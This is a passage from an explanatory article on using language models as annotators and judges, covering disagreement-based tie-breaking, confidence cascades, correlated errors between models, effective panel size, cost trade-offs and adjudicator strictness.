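Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (July 2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, study the same arrangement as a way to reduce computation. In a cascade, smaller models answer first and pass some items on to larger ones. They analyze when a rule for passing items on is "safe", meaning that the cascade can replace the large model without losing accuracy.

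In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied cascades that began with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Each cascade used Jev's label when Jev's confidence was high and sent the remaining items to a language model. It could beat that language model only on items where it used Jev's label, that label was correct, and the language model would have been wrong. They counted at most 14 such items for the best cascade on each of the seven test sets with graded scales.

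The condition is exact only for blind adjudication. An informed adjudicator may label a contested item differently than it would have alone, so the two methods can differ on those items as well.

### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to measure, because each question has an answer key and a fixed number of wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, June 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

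A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Those models are old now, but newer measurements show a similar pattern. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (October 2026), three models answered questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but often only a minority did.

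Some of these shared "errors" are probably mistakes in the answer key. For 134 questions (8.9%) in the image study, all the usable answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key. A separate analysis that collected new human labels had found about as many mistakes in the collection. The researchers therefore use unanimous contradiction to choose questions for human review, not as proof that either side is wrong.

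How often all the models on a panel give the same wrong answer depends heavily on the number of possible answers. Liu (July 2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured this rate and called it the "shared-error floor" because no rule based on agreement can detect such errors. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, where the answer is a number, the panel's most common answer was right only 43% of the time, yet the models never all gave the same wrong number. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, the panel's accuracy was similar, at 46%, but all the models agreed on a wrong option in 14.3% of cases.

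Open answers don't guarantee a low floor, since it was 4.0% on a larger set of olympiad problems. But most labelling tasks are closer to the multiple-choice test, because annotators choose from a short list. On a yes/no task, two annotators who are both wrong must choose the same label.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Other studies measure the error correlation $r$ and convert it into an effective number of judges. The idea comes from survey statistics. If $n$ judges make independent errors, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's errors. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of $r$, the variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (n - 1)r$. The effective number is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

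$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}$$

As the correlation $r$ between ten judges rises from 0 to 1, their effective number falls from ten to one. For any correlation in between, adding judges cannot raise the effective number above $1/r$.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (September 2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses. The ten were really five small open models, each with two different prompts. Their average error correlation was 0.21, so they were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. Other panels fared worse:

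| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE*: seven models, three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: nine models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

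Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. The nine judges in the third row were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on. The items came from a collection on which people often disagree, and an "error" was any answer that differed from the majority of 100 human labels. Ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

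*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (February 2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model of correlated errors, a majority vote's error doesn't fall to zero however many judges are added. In that model, each judge gets a hidden score for each item and is wrong when the score is too low. If every judge is 85% accurate and the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an infinite panel is wrong on about 7% of items.

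The effective number has its own weakness, because it reduces a pattern of errors to one average. Hossain and colleagues changed some of the reference answers so that a group of their judges was wrong together on up to 20% of the items. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent because the judges in the group now seemed to disagree with the rest for reasons of their own. With two annotators, it is better to estimate $c$ directly from a sample of human-labeled items.

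### Do better models share fewer errors?

Better models make fewer errors, but a larger fraction of their errors are shared. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models had more similar errors than pairs of weak ones, even after accounting for developer and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, February 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies, so models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. Among models of similar ability from different developers, mistakes grew more alike as ability rose. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

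The three strong judges in the last row of the table fit the trend. They were right on about 92% of the items, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Strong annotators can still be a good choice because they leave fewer errors in the data. Two judges with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items. The small open models, each labelling with a single prompt, had a correlation of only 0.20 but an error rate of 34%, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16%. However, the strong judges share so many of their mistakes that only about 40% of either judge's errors would reach the adjudicator as disagreements. As annotators improve, fewer items go to the tie-breaker, and a growing share of the remaining errors never reaches it.

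### Models can agree with each other more than with people

A project without an answer key can't calculate error correlations, but it can compare how well models agree with each other and with people. Rao and Callison-Burch did this in September 2026 with Jev and three inexpensive language models, which graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Their measure was a version of kappa that counts a large gap between two grades as worse than a small one. On all seven sets with graded scales, the models agreed more with one another than with the human labels:

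| Texts graded | Agreement between models | Agreement between models and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Answers to questions from the public | 0.70 | 0.46 |

They then took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers in each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about half would have. Jev works quite differently from a language model that reasons in text, but this difference in design did not produce different mistakes.

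These results have at least two possible explanations besides a shared blind spot. The models may be stricter than people. On the learner essays, human raters put 36.3% of the grades in the top levels, while no model put more than 4.2% there in the comparison with Jev. The human labels may also be uncertain. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed with each other. Whatever the cause, agreement between two of these models would be weaker evidence of the human label than a project might assume.

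Mao (August 2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, found a wider gap on a harder task. People and models read summaries of later astronomy papers and decided whether each research question had since been answered, partly addressed, asked again but left open, or ignored. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label to 67 of 90 questions (kappa 0.60). Each had a kappa of only 0.21 with a professional annotation team, and that team had a kappa of 0.17 with the other human annotator.

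If these two models had been the annotators in a tie-breaking pipeline, they would have settled 67 of the 90 labels without an adjudicator, and their kappa would have looked respectable. We can't tell how many of the 67 were wrong, because the two human annotators agreed too little for either to be a reliable standard. Two older models in the same study agreed even more, with a kappa of 0.71, partly because both used only about half of the available labels. Agreement alone therefore can't distinguish shared judgement from a shared habit of choosing the safe label.

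### What reduces shared errors?

The usual advice is to use different kinds of annotators. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (October 2026), for example, recommends models from different families, varied prompts and occasional human checks on selected cases.

Using judges from different model families helps on some tasks but not on others. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same model and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the difference was much smaller, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues also found that strong judges from different developers were about as correlated as strong judges from the same one. Choosing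 a model from a different developer is a reasonable first guess, but a project should check the correlation on its own labelled sample.

Varying the prompts does less to make judges' errors differ. Among Hossain and colleagues' ten judges, pairs with the same style of prompt made errors no more similar than pairs with different styles. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the prompt for the whole panel barely changed the correlation between judges, and asking them to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

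Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but the weak model's extra errors also cause many more disagreements. In Hossain and colleagues' study, pairs of one strong and one small open judge had an average error correlation of only 0.07. With error rates of 8% and 34%, both judges in such a pair would be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges, but they would disagree on about 35%, compared with 6.5%. If the adjudicator were equally accurate on both sets of disagreements, it would have to resolve about 96% of them correctly before the mixed pair gave better final labels.

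The two most accurate models are not always the best pair, because they also have to disagree on the items they get wrong. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (July 2025) found something similar in cascades with a single first model. Llama 3.1 405B had mediocre results by itself but was the best first stage, because it was better at detecting its own errors and passing those items on.

More sophisticated ways of counting votes do little about shared errors. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement and gives reliable annotators more weight. It assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, so when two annotators make the same mistake, it counts their agreement as evidence for the wrong label.

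Annotators can agree on a wrong label, so the pipeline must also include checks of items on which they agree. A rule that flags low-confidence items catches some of these shared errors, but it can miss those that matter most. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev was generally less confident when it was wrong, but it was most confident about the errors that the language models repeated most often.

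Sending a random share of agreed items to the adjudicator doesn't depend on confidence. In the earlier example with correlated errors, if there are 10,000 items, the annotators disagree on 1,275 and agree on 8,725, of which about 860 are wrong. Suppose the project sends 500 of the agreed items to the adjudicator without showing it the annotators' labels. About 49 will have a wrong label. If the adjudicator makes half of the same mistakes and also wrongly rejects 3% of the correct labels, it will object to about 25 wrong labels and 14 correct ones.

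The share of labels the adjudicator objected to, about 8%, therefore differs from the error rate. A person has to settle the 39 disputes. The 25 errors confirmed this way show that at least about 5% of the sampled labels were wrong. The true figure is nearly 10%, because the adjudicator missed the other half of the errors.

The sample corrects only the items in it, but it can show where to look for more errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, for example, the judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the mistakes were incorrect "contradiction" labels, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions. A project that found such a pattern could rewrite the label's definition or send every agreed item with that label to the adjudicator. Rewriting the definition is better if the annotators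 share a mistake because they all had the same unclear instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that something like this explains the strict grades, since the models' criteria may have left out conventions that the human raters followed, but they haven't tested it.

It is uncertain how much a stronger adjudicator can find this way. When Rao and Callison-Burch reran their test with a more expensive model from each of the same three developers, those models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors. An adjudicator like these would approve most of the shared mistakes in the sample, so a person also needs to check some items on which the adjudicator and the annotators agree.

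## Does it beat a vote, or simply using the stronger model throughout?

On yes/no labels, a blind tie-breaker gives the same labels as a vote of the same three models, so its only advantage is lower cost. When labels have several parts, an adjudicator can do much better than a vote. In most experiments so far, adjudication is about as accurate as having a strong model label everything, and it costs less. Some results overstate the benefit because the researchers compared adjudication with a single model that wasn't the best available.

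### Yes/no labels

Badshah and Sajjad tested their True/False pipeline in March 2025 on 7,500 answers to factual questions. GPT-3.5-turbo graded the 1,318 answers (17.6%) on which Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B disagreed. The table shows each grader's agreement (Cohen's kappa) with the majority of three human graders, averaged here over four of the models that wrote the answers.

| Question set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | Pipeline |
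|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Natural Questions | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The pipeline had the highest kappa in all 16 combinations of answering model and question set. It even beat DeepSeek-V3, a newer and larger model that it did not use.

GPT-3.5-turbo helped even though it was usually a worse grader than Llama, because it only had to be right more often than Llama on the contested answers, which is easier than being right more often overall. If Llama is wrong on 5% of answers and Mistral on 9%, independently of each other, they disagree on 13.1% of answers, and Llama is right on only 65% of these. A third grader with an independent error rate of 8% is right on 92% of them. Using it to settle the disagreements gives the pipeline an error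 rate of 1.5%, compared with 5% for Llama alone. Real graders share some errors, so the real gain is smaller, but a tie-breaker can be useful without being the strongest of the three.

The method is equivalent to a three-way vote, so their scores could differ only for reasons other than the voting rule, such as a model answering differently on a second run or the software misreading a verdict. Badshah and colleagues gave the published version of the method a more accurate name, "Consensus via Lightweight Efficient Voting". The pipeline made 16,318 calls, 27% fewer than the 22,500 a full vote would have made. How much money that saves depends on the price of the third model.

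Badshah and Sajjad write that arbitration raised kappa on AmbigQA from 0.467 to 0.773, but 0.467 can't be the score of either of the first two graders, Llama and Mistral, on answers from the four models in the table. On those answers, Llama never scored below 0.888 and Mistral never below 0.853. The pipeline's average gain over Llama was about 0.04.

Gains were larger on FreshQA, a set of questions about recent events. Llama and Mistral disagreed on as many as 44.3% of one model's answers. The pipeline's macro-F1, a score that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight however rare either is, was 0.06 to 0.16 higher than that of the best of the five single graders, depending on which model wrote the answers.

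Tie-breaking could easily miss some mistakes on FreshQA. The researchers found that graders often marked outdated answers True, and when the first two graders both do this, the third never sees the answer. For example, when asked when the Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins, a model answered January 1, 2023. The reference answer was November 24, 2024, but a grader accepted the model's answer and wrote that the date matched the information provided.

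### Labels with several parts

Open-ended labels are harder to vote on. Negi and colleagues compared their adjudicator with several voting rules on such labels for customer reviews. The adjudicator saw each sentence and all three annotators' labels. In the simpler task, a label gives an opinion's target, wording and sentiment. The harder task adds a category, such as food quality.

The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the pipeline's labels that match a human label, and recall is the share of the human labels that the pipeline finds. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

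$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The exact vote keeps an opinion only if at least two annotators gave identical labels, while the part-by-part vote takes a majority on each part of similar labels. These are the F1 scores for the largest models in the study, which have roughly 20 to 32 billion parameters:

| Task and reviews | Best annotator alone | Exact vote | Part-by-part vote | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
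| Three parts, restaurants (2014 set) | 68.7 | 69.0 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| Three parts, restaurants (2015 set) | 62.0 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Three parts, restaurants (2016 set) | 65.4 | 64.6 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| Four parts, restaurants | 28.4 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 40.5 |
| Four parts, laptops | 15.8 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 19.0 |

On three-part labels, the adjudicator won on two of these three sets and the exact vote won on the other. The adjudicator led the best annotator by at most 1.8 points, and it was not significantly better than all three annotators on any of the sets. On four-part labels it was significantly better than all of them, and on restaurant reviews it beat both votes by 13 points.

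The exact vote did badly on four-part labels because it discarded most of them. On restaurant reviews, it had slightly higher precision than the adjudicator (45.8% against 41.1%) but much lower recall (19.4% against 40.0%). The vote might still suit a project that needs a small number of fairly reliable labels.

The adjudicator also had more room to improve on a vote with four-part labels than with three-part ones. An exact vote can only copy an annotator's label. A part-by-part vote can also recombine parts, for example by taking the target from one annotator and the category from another, though at most 10% of its labels were recombinations. Only the adjudicator can generate a part that nobody proposed, because only the adjudicator reads the review again. On three-part labels, 94% of its answers were copies, so it did much the same job as the vote, but on four-part labels a third of its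 answers contained something new.

On restaurant reviews, the adjudicator mostly found the same opinions as the best annotator but categorized them more accurately, which accounted for most of the improvement. Its F1 for the category alone was 71.8, compared with the best annotator's 54.9. For the target, the scores were 72.7 and 69.4, and for the opinion words they were nearly the same.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from seeing the other models' labels. The researchers tuned the adjudicator's prompt with software that automatically improves prompts by testing them on a separate set of human-labelled examples. The adjudicator may have learned the human annotators' labelling habits from those examples, while the voting rules were not tuned on them. A fairer test would have the best annotator reread each review with an equally well-tuned prompt, but without the other models' labels.

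An adjudicator can also lose information that the annotators had. This happened with Qwen3-14B, the mid-sized adjudicator that did worse than it had as an annotator. On the 2014 restaurant reviews, an exact vote on the same three sets of labels scored 66.0, more than four points above Qwen3-14B and about the same as the small reasoning model that replaced it. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-14B did badly because, unlike the other adjudicators, it didn't reason at length before answering. But on four-part restaurant labels it scored 30.0, against 22.9 for the best annotator, so the lack of reasoning can't fully explain its poor result. Since a vote takes almost no computation once the annotators have finished, it makes sense to calculate one before running an adjudicator.

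Even the best four-part labels in this study were poor. A model trained on human-labelled reviews scored 60.6 on restaurants and 42.6 on laptops, which have 112 categories. The pipeline cost 1.7 to 3.6 cents per sentence, compared with about 55 cents for one pass by a crowd worker. But Negi and colleagues did not test whether a tie-breaker saves calls to an expensive model, because their adjudicator processed every sentence and was no stronger than the best annotator.

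### Using the strong model throughout

Two studies from September 2026 compared cascades with a much more expensive model that labelled everything. In both cascades, Jev, the model that returns only probabilities, labels first. A stronger model then labels the items on which Jev's confidence is below a threshold, without seeing Jev's answer. The stronger model is used when confidence is low rather than when annotators disagree, but as with tie-breaking, the question is whether using it only on the difficult items makes the labels worse.

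In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the stronger model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the task was to choose the better of two responses. The researchers set the threshold on a small labelled sample and then tested the cascade on other pairs:

| Pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cascade | Sent to GPT-6 Astra | Cost compared with GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
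| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new pairs (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench contains harder problems with objectively correct answers. The last two rows come from a live test whose rules the researchers fixed before calling any model. They chose tasks they expected to be difficult for Jev, to see whether the cascade would send enough pairs to GPT-6 Astra. It did, but this left little room to save money, because a cascade can be cheap only if its first model can handle most cases itself.

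On RewardBench the cascade beat GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 2.0). This was possible because Jev and GPT-6 Astra made different mistakes. On the full set of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, Jev was right on 60 that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, and the reverse was true of 54. Jev's confidence was usually low when it was wrong, so the cascade could use the better answer more often than not.

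Two results give reason to doubt that the cascade improved on the strong model. When a member of the team relabelled a sample of disputed RewardBench pairs, the new labels favoured GPT-6 Astra over Jev, so part of the lead may come from mistakes in the original labels. GPT-6 Astra was also not the best single model on this task. On the full RewardBench sample, the cascade scored 93.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 94.3% and Skywork, a small model trained to score responses, scored 94.0%.

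Changing the strong model affected accuracy more than adding a cascade did. Over 4,850 judgments from three benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra was right on 90.0%, and a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra was right on 90.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that cost half as much as GPT-6 Astra, was right on 91.1% on its own. Putting Jev in front of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 91.2% and cut the cost by about another two thirds. The researchers tested many thresholds on the same items, so the cascade figures may be slightly optimistic. Still, the results suggest finding the best single model for the task first, then checking whether a cascade can reduce the cost.

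Rao and Callison-Burch used the stricter comparison from the start. For each of nine sets of human-labelled texts, they compared the cascade with the most accurate single judge, which could be the cascade's own first model. They set the threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, for 50 different splits. With inexpensive language models as the second stage, the best result for a cascade starting with Jev was an average gain of 1.5 points, on replies to health questions. On six of the nine sets, the cascade was worse than the best single judge, by 0.1 to 7.3 points.

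Choosing the threshold on the same texts used for scoring makes a cascade look as good as possible, but even then the gain never exceeded 2.7 points. With more expensive second models, no cascade beat the best single judge from either price range by more than 1.7 points. This is mostly because the second model tended to repeat Jev's confident mistakes.

The answer format is a simpler explanation for the 7.3-point loss on single turns of dialogue. Jev can either choose a label or give a score. The cascade had it choose labels, but Jev was the best single judge on this set when it gave scores. Switching to scores would have helped more than adding another model.

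But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost. So the two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compared its cascades mainly with GPT-6 Astra and found equal or slightly better accuracy at a lower cost. Rao and Callison-Burch compared theirs with the best judge on each set and found a lower cost and little or no gain in accuracy.

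They also tested Perplexity's Decider, an open model that works like Jev, and found that comparing a cascade only with its second model can be misleading. On essays by language learners, a cascade from the Decider to Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Gemini by 17.4 points by keeping nearly all of the Decider's labels. At best, the cascade was right on about 47% of the grades, while the Decider alone was right on 51% when it gave scores. Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the grades that the Decider got wrong when choosing labels, and on 52.8% of those that the Decider got right. Letting Gemini settle the uncertain cases, on the assumption that it was the stronger model, would have made the labels worse.

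A jury of small models is another possible replacement for one strong judge. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024, partly because judges from different companies might cancel out each other's biases. Rao and Callison-Burch combined their judges' existing verdicts by taking the middle one. The jury was not significantly more accurate than its best member in any of their test conditions. A jury can still be useful if nobody knows which member is best, but testing the members on a small labelled sample might be a cheaper way to find out.

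Badshah and Sajjad, and Negi and colleagues, had an interest in the results because they tested their own methods. Jev belongs to the company TypeSafe, and Rao and Callison-Burch state that they received no incentive from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors. The acknowledgements in *JEV-as-a-Judge* list a US government grant, a Carnegie Mellon research centre and free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, so any influence from the free access would more likely have favoured the strong model than the cascade.

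### Disagreement or low confidence as the trigger?

A tie-breaking pipeline needs two annotators to label every item before it can find a disagreement, while a confidence rule needs only one. Moving the rule's threshold sends more or fewer items to the strong model, but it is hard to choose a threshold that will also work on new items.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced cascades of judge models with a guarantee that the labels they accept will agree with people at a chosen rate. The method sets the threshold for accepting a label on a sample of human-labelled items. It has to allow for chance, because a threshold that works well on 100 items may do worse on the next 100.

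*JEV-as-a-Judge* uses a related rule, which limits how much accuracy the cascade may lose compared with the strong model. Each labelled item gets a value $x$. It is −1 if the strong model is right and the cascade is wrong, +1 if the cascade is right and the strong model is wrong, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The rule accepts a threshold only if

$$\bar{x} - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

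where $\bar{x}$ is the average of these values, $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of items. The left side is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy, and it may not fall below a loss of two points.

On 100 pairs from PPE, for example, the cascade lost exactly two points at a threshold of 0.9. If it lost two pairs and gained none, $\bar{x}$ is −0.02 and $s$ is about 0.14, so the cautious estimate is a loss of 4.3 points. The rule therefore gave a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.9, and at 0.95 the cascade lost nothing on the sample.

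The margin matters a great deal. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples from their existing data, chose a threshold on each and tested it on the remaining pairs. When they considered only the average loss, the threshold lost more than two points in 40–50% of the draws. With the cautious rule and 96 labelled pairs, this happened in about 5%. Both figures assume that new items resemble the labelled ones. An earlier threshold for GPT-5.6 Sol, chosen with the simpler rule on a poorly matched sample with only 32 JudgeBench pairs, lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

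None of these studies tests both triggers on the same items with two different annotators, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* allows a limited comparison. Jev judged every pair twice, with the two responses in opposite orders, so the two runs can stand in for two very similar annotators. On JudgeBench, the runs disagreed on 11.1% of pairs, were both right on 74.0%, and were both wrong on the remaining 14.9%. A disagreement rule would have accepted all of those shared errors. On RewardBench, both runs were wrong on 5.5% of pairs and disagreed on 3.7%.

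The confidence rule caught far more of Jev's mistakes than the disagreement rule did. With a threshold of 0.9, it sent 90% of them to GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench and 82% on RewardBench. It also sent many more pairs in total, so the two rules weren't compared at equal cost. Adding the disagreement rule would have sent only three more pairs, because Jev's confidence in its first answer was already below 0.9 on 92 of the 95 pairs where its answer changed. Two different models would disagree more often than two runs of Jev, and their disagreements would catch more mistakes, so this is an unusually hard test for the disagreement rule.

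But a confidence rule can fail completely. A common measure of whether confidence is informative is how often a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones, so no threshold can help. Jev scored 0.88 on RewardBench, but 0.50 when it had to spot made-up content in long answers without a source to check them against. Rao and Callison-Burch measured 0.49 on the learner essays.

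Jev's confidence scores are also better suited to this job than those of many ordinary language models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also tested GPT-4.1 mini as the first model, which kept only 48% of its RewardBench labels and 8% of its JudgeBench labels at the threshold required. Gemini 3 Flash kept far more, but the cascade then lost 4.4 points on JudgeBench. Someone whose annotators give unreliable confidence scores may do better with a disagreement rule, which needs neither scores nor a threshold. If the scores are good, a confidence rule is cheaper and easier to adjust. A project can compare the two rules on a few hundred human-labelled items by counting how many wrong labels each catches for the same number of calls to the strong model.

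### When does it save money?

If a call to a weak annotator costs $w$, a call to the strong model costs $s$, and the annotators disagree on a share $d$ of items, then

$$\text{cost per item} = 2w + ds$$

Labelling everything with the strong model costs $s$, so the pipeline is cheaper when

$$d < 1 - \frac{2w}{s}$$

Suppose, for example, that a weak call costs 1 and a strong call costs 10. The pipeline then saves money as long as the annotators disagree on less than 80% of items. The table uses two real disagreement rates, 17.6% from the graded answers in Badshah and Sajjad and 58% from the finite element study described earlier.

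| Method | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| Vote of three weak models | 3.0 |
| Two weak annotators, 17.6% contested | 3.8 |
| Two weak annotators, 58% contested | 7.8 |
| Three weak annotators, 58% contested | 8.8 |
| Strong model alone | 10.0 |
| Vote of two weak models and the strong one | 12.0 |

The price difference matters as much as the disagreement rate. If the strong model costs three times as much as a weak one, the pipeline saves money only when the annotators disagree on less than a third of items. If it costs twice as much or less, the pipeline never saves money.

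The formula usually underestimates the cost slightly, because contested items tend to cost more than average. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the cascade sent 31.5% of the 1,610 test pairs to GPT-6 Astra but cost 41.4% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone. Jev accounted for less than one percentage point of that, so an escalated pair cost about 1.3 times as much as an average one. Many of the escalated pairs came from JudgeBench, where the problems are harder. An informed adjudicator costs even more because it also reads the annotators' labels and reasons.

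A confidence rule with one annotator costs $w + ds$, where $d$ is now the share of items with low confidence. Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra about $12, so the cost of a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra depends almost entirely on how many items reach GPT-6 Astra.

When each text needs several labels, asking for them all in one request may be a simpler way to save money. Rao and Callison-Burch first asked the language models about one criterion at a time, then repeated the test with all of a text's criteria together. This cut the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by about 45%, and the study's main conclusions stayed the same. But the cascades then saved less, costing less than half as much as the best language model on only four of the nine sets, down from seven.

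A cascade can also save time, but only on items that the first model settles. In a live run on 510 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the typical pair took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 Astra alone. On the harder tasks in the later live test, typical times were nearly the same, at 1.87 and 1.91 seconds, because most pairs needed both models.

For a small project, a cascade may not save enough to be worth the work. At about $12 per 1,000 judgments, GPT-6 Astra would label 10,000 items for roughly $120. A cascade at 41% of that price would save about $70, but someone would first have to label about 100 items by hand to set the threshold. For a million items, the same cascade would save about $7,000.

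## What biases does the adjudicator add?

If an adjudicator has a habit, such as passing doubtful answers, most of its mistakes will be in the same direction. Suppose two annotators grade answers as pass or fail and disagree on 20% of them. If one adjudicator would pass 70% of the contested answers and another would pass 30%, the overall pass rate would be 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 8 percentage points higher with the first, even though the answers and the annotators' labels are the same.

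The adjudicator's accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes bias the pass rate. Suppose 20% of answers are contested and half of those deserve to pass. If the adjudicator decides a fifth of the contested answers wrongly, it makes mistakes on 4% of all answers. The overall pass rate is still correct if it wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, but it is 4 points too high if all the mistakes are bad answers that it passed.

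A large vote reduces the effect of any one judge's biases. In a panel of nine, a judge changes a yes/no result only when the other eight split evenly. An adjudicator decides every item the annotators disagree on. With two annotators and yes/no labels, a blind adjudicator has no more influence than the third voter in a three-way vote. But an adjudicator with the final say can also overrule the majority when there are three or more annotators.

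### Strictness

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges' standards can differ. In April and May 2026, they asked AI systems questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They split the reference answers to the expert-level questions into 5,414 short claims, and three models judged whether each system's answer stated each claim. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%.

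The majority of the three judges decided each verdict, so the researchers also removed one judge at a time to see how often it had broken a tie. The remaining two disagreed on 22.0% of claims without GPT-5.4, 14.0% without Claude and 11.1% without Gemini. GPT-5.4 broke the most ties because its standard was between the other two judges' standards.

Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of claims, and their pass rates differ by 21.8 points, so Claude must have been the one that passed the claim in about 99% of their disagreements. Random mistakes would have split more evenly.

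The three judges were not unanimous on about 24% of claims. If one of them had decided all of these and kept its own verdict, the results would have been very different from the vote:

| Who decides the contested claims | Contested claims passed | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 55% | 53.6% |
| Majority of the three | about 57% | about 54% |
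| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 97% | 63.5% |

The judges' overall pass rates differ by 22 points, but their pass rates on the contested claims differ by more than 90, because those are the only claims on which their differing standards affect the verdict. An adjudicator from outside the panel would probably have a less extreme pass rate on these claims, since its verdicts would not have helped determine which claims were contested. We can't tell from the pass rates alone which judge was right.

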